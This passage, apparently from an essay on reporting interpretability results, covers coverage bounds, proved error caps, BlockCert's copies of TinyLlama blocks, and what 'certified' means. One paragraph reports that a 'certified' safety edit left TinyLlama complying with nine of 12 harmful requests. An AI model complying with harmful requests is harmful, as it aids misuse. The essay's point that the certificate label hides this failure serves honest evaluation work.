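In one experiment, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The proposed explanation was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24 percent of pairs were compatible. But the well-explained bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the middle six mostly fell outside it.

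That pattern also held for new inputs. When a classifier selected them by position alone, 81 percent of pairs were compatible and 90 percent of swaps succeeded. With a classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder, the figures were 97 and 98 percent, respectively. The test on new inputs matters because the search builds each bucket to have at least 98 percent compatible pairs, so a high score on the original inputs is expected.

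A bucket can also score high because its swaps are a weak test. In another experiment, the explanation specified which part of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state represents the language spoken in a city. Its accuracy on held-out swaps was 14.3 percent. The method found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98 percent accuracy. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would also pass. Li and Tan's team concludes that the learned representation separates a few large language groups and doesn't capture language in general.

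A report that uses buckets should therefore give each bucket's share of inputs and its coverage, and state whether the explanation predicts any change in that bucket. The method needs a task and a candidate explanation to start from, and the experiments mostly involved explanations with a single variable.

### Combining coverage with a proved cap

The inequality that exposed the doubtful maximum for BlockCert's block 15 also turns coverage into a limit on the mean error. Suppose someone has proved that the error never exceeds M on the domain, and let c be the lower confidence bound on coverage at tolerance τ. Then, with the same confidence,

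mean error ≤ cτ + (1 − c)M

The mean here is over the whole distribution, not the sample. The limit still holds if the true coverage is higher than c, because fewer inputs can then have errors above τ, and M is at least as large as τ.

Take c = 0.999 and τ = 0.01. A tester can support this coverage at 95 percent confidence with 2,995 random tests that all pass. The result depends on the cap:

| Proved cap M | Contribution of covered inputs | Contribution of uncovered inputs | Limit on mean error |
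|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

With a cap of 1,000, a stricter tolerance would hardly lower the limit, since nearly all of it comes from the one input in a thousand that may be uncovered. Lowering the limit to 0.02 by testing alone would take about 300,000 passes. If a verifier reduced the cap to 10, the original tests would give the same limit.

Coverage at more than one tolerance gives a tighter limit. Suppose at least 95 percent of inputs have errors within 0.01, at least 99.9 percent have errors within 0.1, and the cap is 1. Using only the first figure, the mean error is at most about 0.06, and using only the second, about 0.10. Together they give

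0.95 × 0.01 + 0.049 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0154

Both confidence bounds must hold at once, so the tester has to divide the allowed chance of error between them.

Coverage can fall when the input distribution changes, but the cap holds for any distribution on the domain. By the B-fold rule, a coverage of 99.9 percent can fall to 99 percent in deployment if B is 10. The limit on the mean error then rises from 1.01 to about 10 if the cap is 1,000, and from 0.011 to 0.02 if the cap is 1.

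Taken alone, a vacuous proved bound is less informative than a good coverage figure, as people often object, but it becomes useful when combined with one. A bound of 1 on the error, together with 99.9 percent coverage, limits the mean error to 0.011, which neither number could do alone. The programs that imitate attention heads have this bound without any verifier, because their error is one minus the overlap, which can't exceed 1.

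Some bounds are too large to usefully limit the mean error, even when coverage is high. The composition theorem's bound for TinyLlama is around 10¹⁰⁶, so the uncovered share would have to be smaller than about one in 10¹⁰⁶ for the limit on the mean to be useful. Reporting this bound is still worthwhile, because it lets readers see that someone tried to limit the worst case by this method and failed. Readers might take the huge number as a sign of a bad surrogate, so the report should call the bound vacuous and put the largest error found beside it.

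### Proved, measured and not claimed

Readers can easily confuse entries with different kinds of support in the same table. Somani's paper on GPT-2-sized circuits separates them under three headings: verified, measured but not formally verified, and not claimed.

The verified list covers the three-connection quotation circuit on its 1,280 prompts. It includes the claim that every connection is necessary. Somani calls a connection necessary if removing it changes the answer on at least one prompt, so one example per connection is enough to prove the claim, although removing any one of them changes the answer on 640 prompts. The claim that the circuit chooses the right mark has to hold on all 1,280 prompts.

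The measured list includes the model's perplexity, which rose from 24.67 to 25.57 in the rebuilt version, and the difference between the scores given by the proof's exact arithmetic and those the running program produces. The largest difference observed was about 10⁻⁸, so the link between the proved circuit and the running one rests on measurement.

The items under "not claimed" rule out conclusions that a reader would otherwise be likely to draw, such as that the original model's attention works the way the program does. Somani excluded this conclusion because of a test on the unmodified model. With the two attention heads originally chosen for the circuit disabled, the model still picked the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. It therefore has another way to close most quotations, which the verified circuit doesn't describe.

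Asiaee's paper on intervention tests ends with a checklist. According to its statistical entries, researchers should state the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and the score they average, and report a confidence sequence along with the estimate. If they steered the tests toward likely failures, they should also report the share of steered tests and confirm that they used importance weights. If they examined many components, they should either correct for that or state plainly that their intervals are "post-selection" and optimistic.

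Asiaee also recommends repeating the evaluation under several intervention distributions, from mild to severe. In one result, a network that kept only the half of a layer's units whose values vary most had a fidelity of 0.990 when each remaining unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but 0.689 when the chance was 50 percent. Reporting only one of these figures would mislead readers interested in the other condition.

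The checklist has no entry for a worst case because the method certifies averages. A worst case could go under Somani's headings, but none of them is for a confidence bound. A researcher who uses both still has to add how hard anyone searched for large errors and which inputs fail.

### The TinyLlama result restated

With these entries, the result for BlockCert's copies of TinyLlama's blocks could read as follows:

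For each of TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat's 22 blocks, a Python copy with the same weights received the inputs recorded from the original. On 90 tokens from four short English prompts, 94 to 100 percent of each copy's output vectors were within 0.01 of the original's in the Euclidean norm. When copied blocks ran together on ten more varied prompts (251 tokens), the largest difference at any layer was 2.13. With all 22 blocks copied, perplexity on those prompts changed by 0.00006. The prompts are not a random sample, so these figures give no confidence bound on coverage, and there was no search for larger errors. The copy of block 15 failed on a few tokens in a prompt with safety-related phrases, though replacing that block alone left the loss on the ten varied prompts within tolerance. A theorem checked in Lean limits the whole model's error if every block meets a stated error limit and Lipschitz constant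 on all inputs, but nobody has proved that these blocks do, so TinyLlama has no proved error bound. These results do not establish any coverage or error limit on other prompts, or that the copies are easier to understand than the originals.

The tolerance of 0.01, the prompts that gave the lowest coverage and some of the published maxima still need checking against the certificates. The statement should then give each block's observed maximum and list the "selected blocks" replaced in the run that gave the difference of 2.13.

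The restated result still supports the conclusion that the Python program runs TinyLlama's blocks almost as the original software does on the tested prompts, which is what someone would want to know before using the copies for experiments. It also shows what further work would add. Drawing 59 prompts at random from a stated collection would allow a confidence bound, and running gradient descent on the inputs would give a better idea of the worst rounding error.

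### What "certified" can mean

The abstract of Andric's paper describes "machine-checkable certificates that bound approximation error". A reader familiar with the verification literature would probably take this to mean an error limit for every input in some region. Andric later explains that the certificates are "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries" and not formal proofs, but many readers will see only the abstract's description.

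Researchers use "certified" for at least three kinds of support. Each includes something a computer can check, so "machine-checkable" doesn't distinguish them. Asking what would show a claim to be false helps tell them apart.

| Kind of certificate | Example | What a checker can confirm | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Andric's block certificates | The same files and prompts give the recorded numbers | A rerun that gives different numbers |
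| Statistical | Asiaee's fidelity certificates | The interval follows from the recorded scores | A true average outside the interval |
| Formal | Somani's check of 1,280 prompts | Every step of the proof | One listed prompt on which the circuit chooses the wrong mark |

If a new prompt produced an error of a million, that would refute a formal certificate covering the prompt. Andric's replay certificates would all remain true, because they concern only the recorded prompts. A statistical certificate of 99 percent coverage could also remain true.

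The checker for a statistical certificate can't determine from the scores whether the researcher sampled as described or discarded unfavorable runs. NAAIMES recommends keeping complete logs and labeling each run as debugging, development or final testing, which gives an outside reader some way to check.

One could defend Andric's use of "certificate" on the grounds that a certificate is a document someone else can check, and that proof-carrying code inspired the format. The replay check is also useful. NAAIMES notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. BlockCert's hashes and reruns support reproducibility well, but external validity, meaning that results carry over to real conditions, needs different evidence.

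The word "certified" is more misleading when the recorded result is poor. Andric also uses it for a safety edit to TinyLlama's block 15. By a simple keyword test, the unedited model refused none of 12 harmful requests, and the edited one refused three. The certificate records both scores accurately, but a reader who hears only that the edit is certified would not guess that the model still failed to refuse nine of the 12 requests.

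The word "guarantee" causes the same trouble, and it helps to state exactly what is guaranteed. BlockCert guarantees that rerunning these files will reproduce these errors. It guarantees that the copy stays close to the original only on the 90 tokens, so a report of that guarantee is accurate only if it includes this limit.

The word "sound" carries a similar risk. The "local soundness" in Andric's theorem and the "empirical local soundness" of the certificates differ in name only by the word "empirical", which is easy to drop in a summary. Calling the second "replay accuracy on the traced tokens" would be harder to misread. For a method that depends on a sampled maximum, such as the certificates for GPT-2's deeper layers, "sound if the sampled allowance is large enough" includes the condition.

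### When readers want one number

A table of nine entries is a lot to compare when choosing between two surrogates. NAAIMES calls summary statistics useful for headline comparisons but "insufficient on their own". NIST's announcement gives an example of what they can hide. A group of language models averaged about 83 percent on each of two tasks, answering questions about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more likely to get a logic question right on one attempt and wrong on another, while the table questions differed more from each other. Asking several times and taking the most common answer might therefore help more with logic than with tables, although the averages are the same.

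The limit on the mean error is the best single number when harm grows in proportion to the error. It can be the same for a surrogate that is always off by 1.01 and for one that is nearly exact on 99.9 percent of inputs and off by 1,000 on the rest. The second is much better for a researcher drawing rough conclusions about typical behavior, but the first may be the only acceptable one for a controller that must never make a large mistake.

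The right headline number depends on the use. A user who sends ordinary requests can start from the lower confidence bound on coverage per request, and an engineer who needs a limit in every case can start from the proved bound. Either way, one sentence can give both numbers. For the invented surrogate, it could read: "With 95 percent confidence, at least 98.4 percent of requests like those in the log have an error within 0.01 at every token, and the proved limit on any token's error is 15 for inputs inside the stated box." Without a proof, the second half would be "and no limit is known for the rest".
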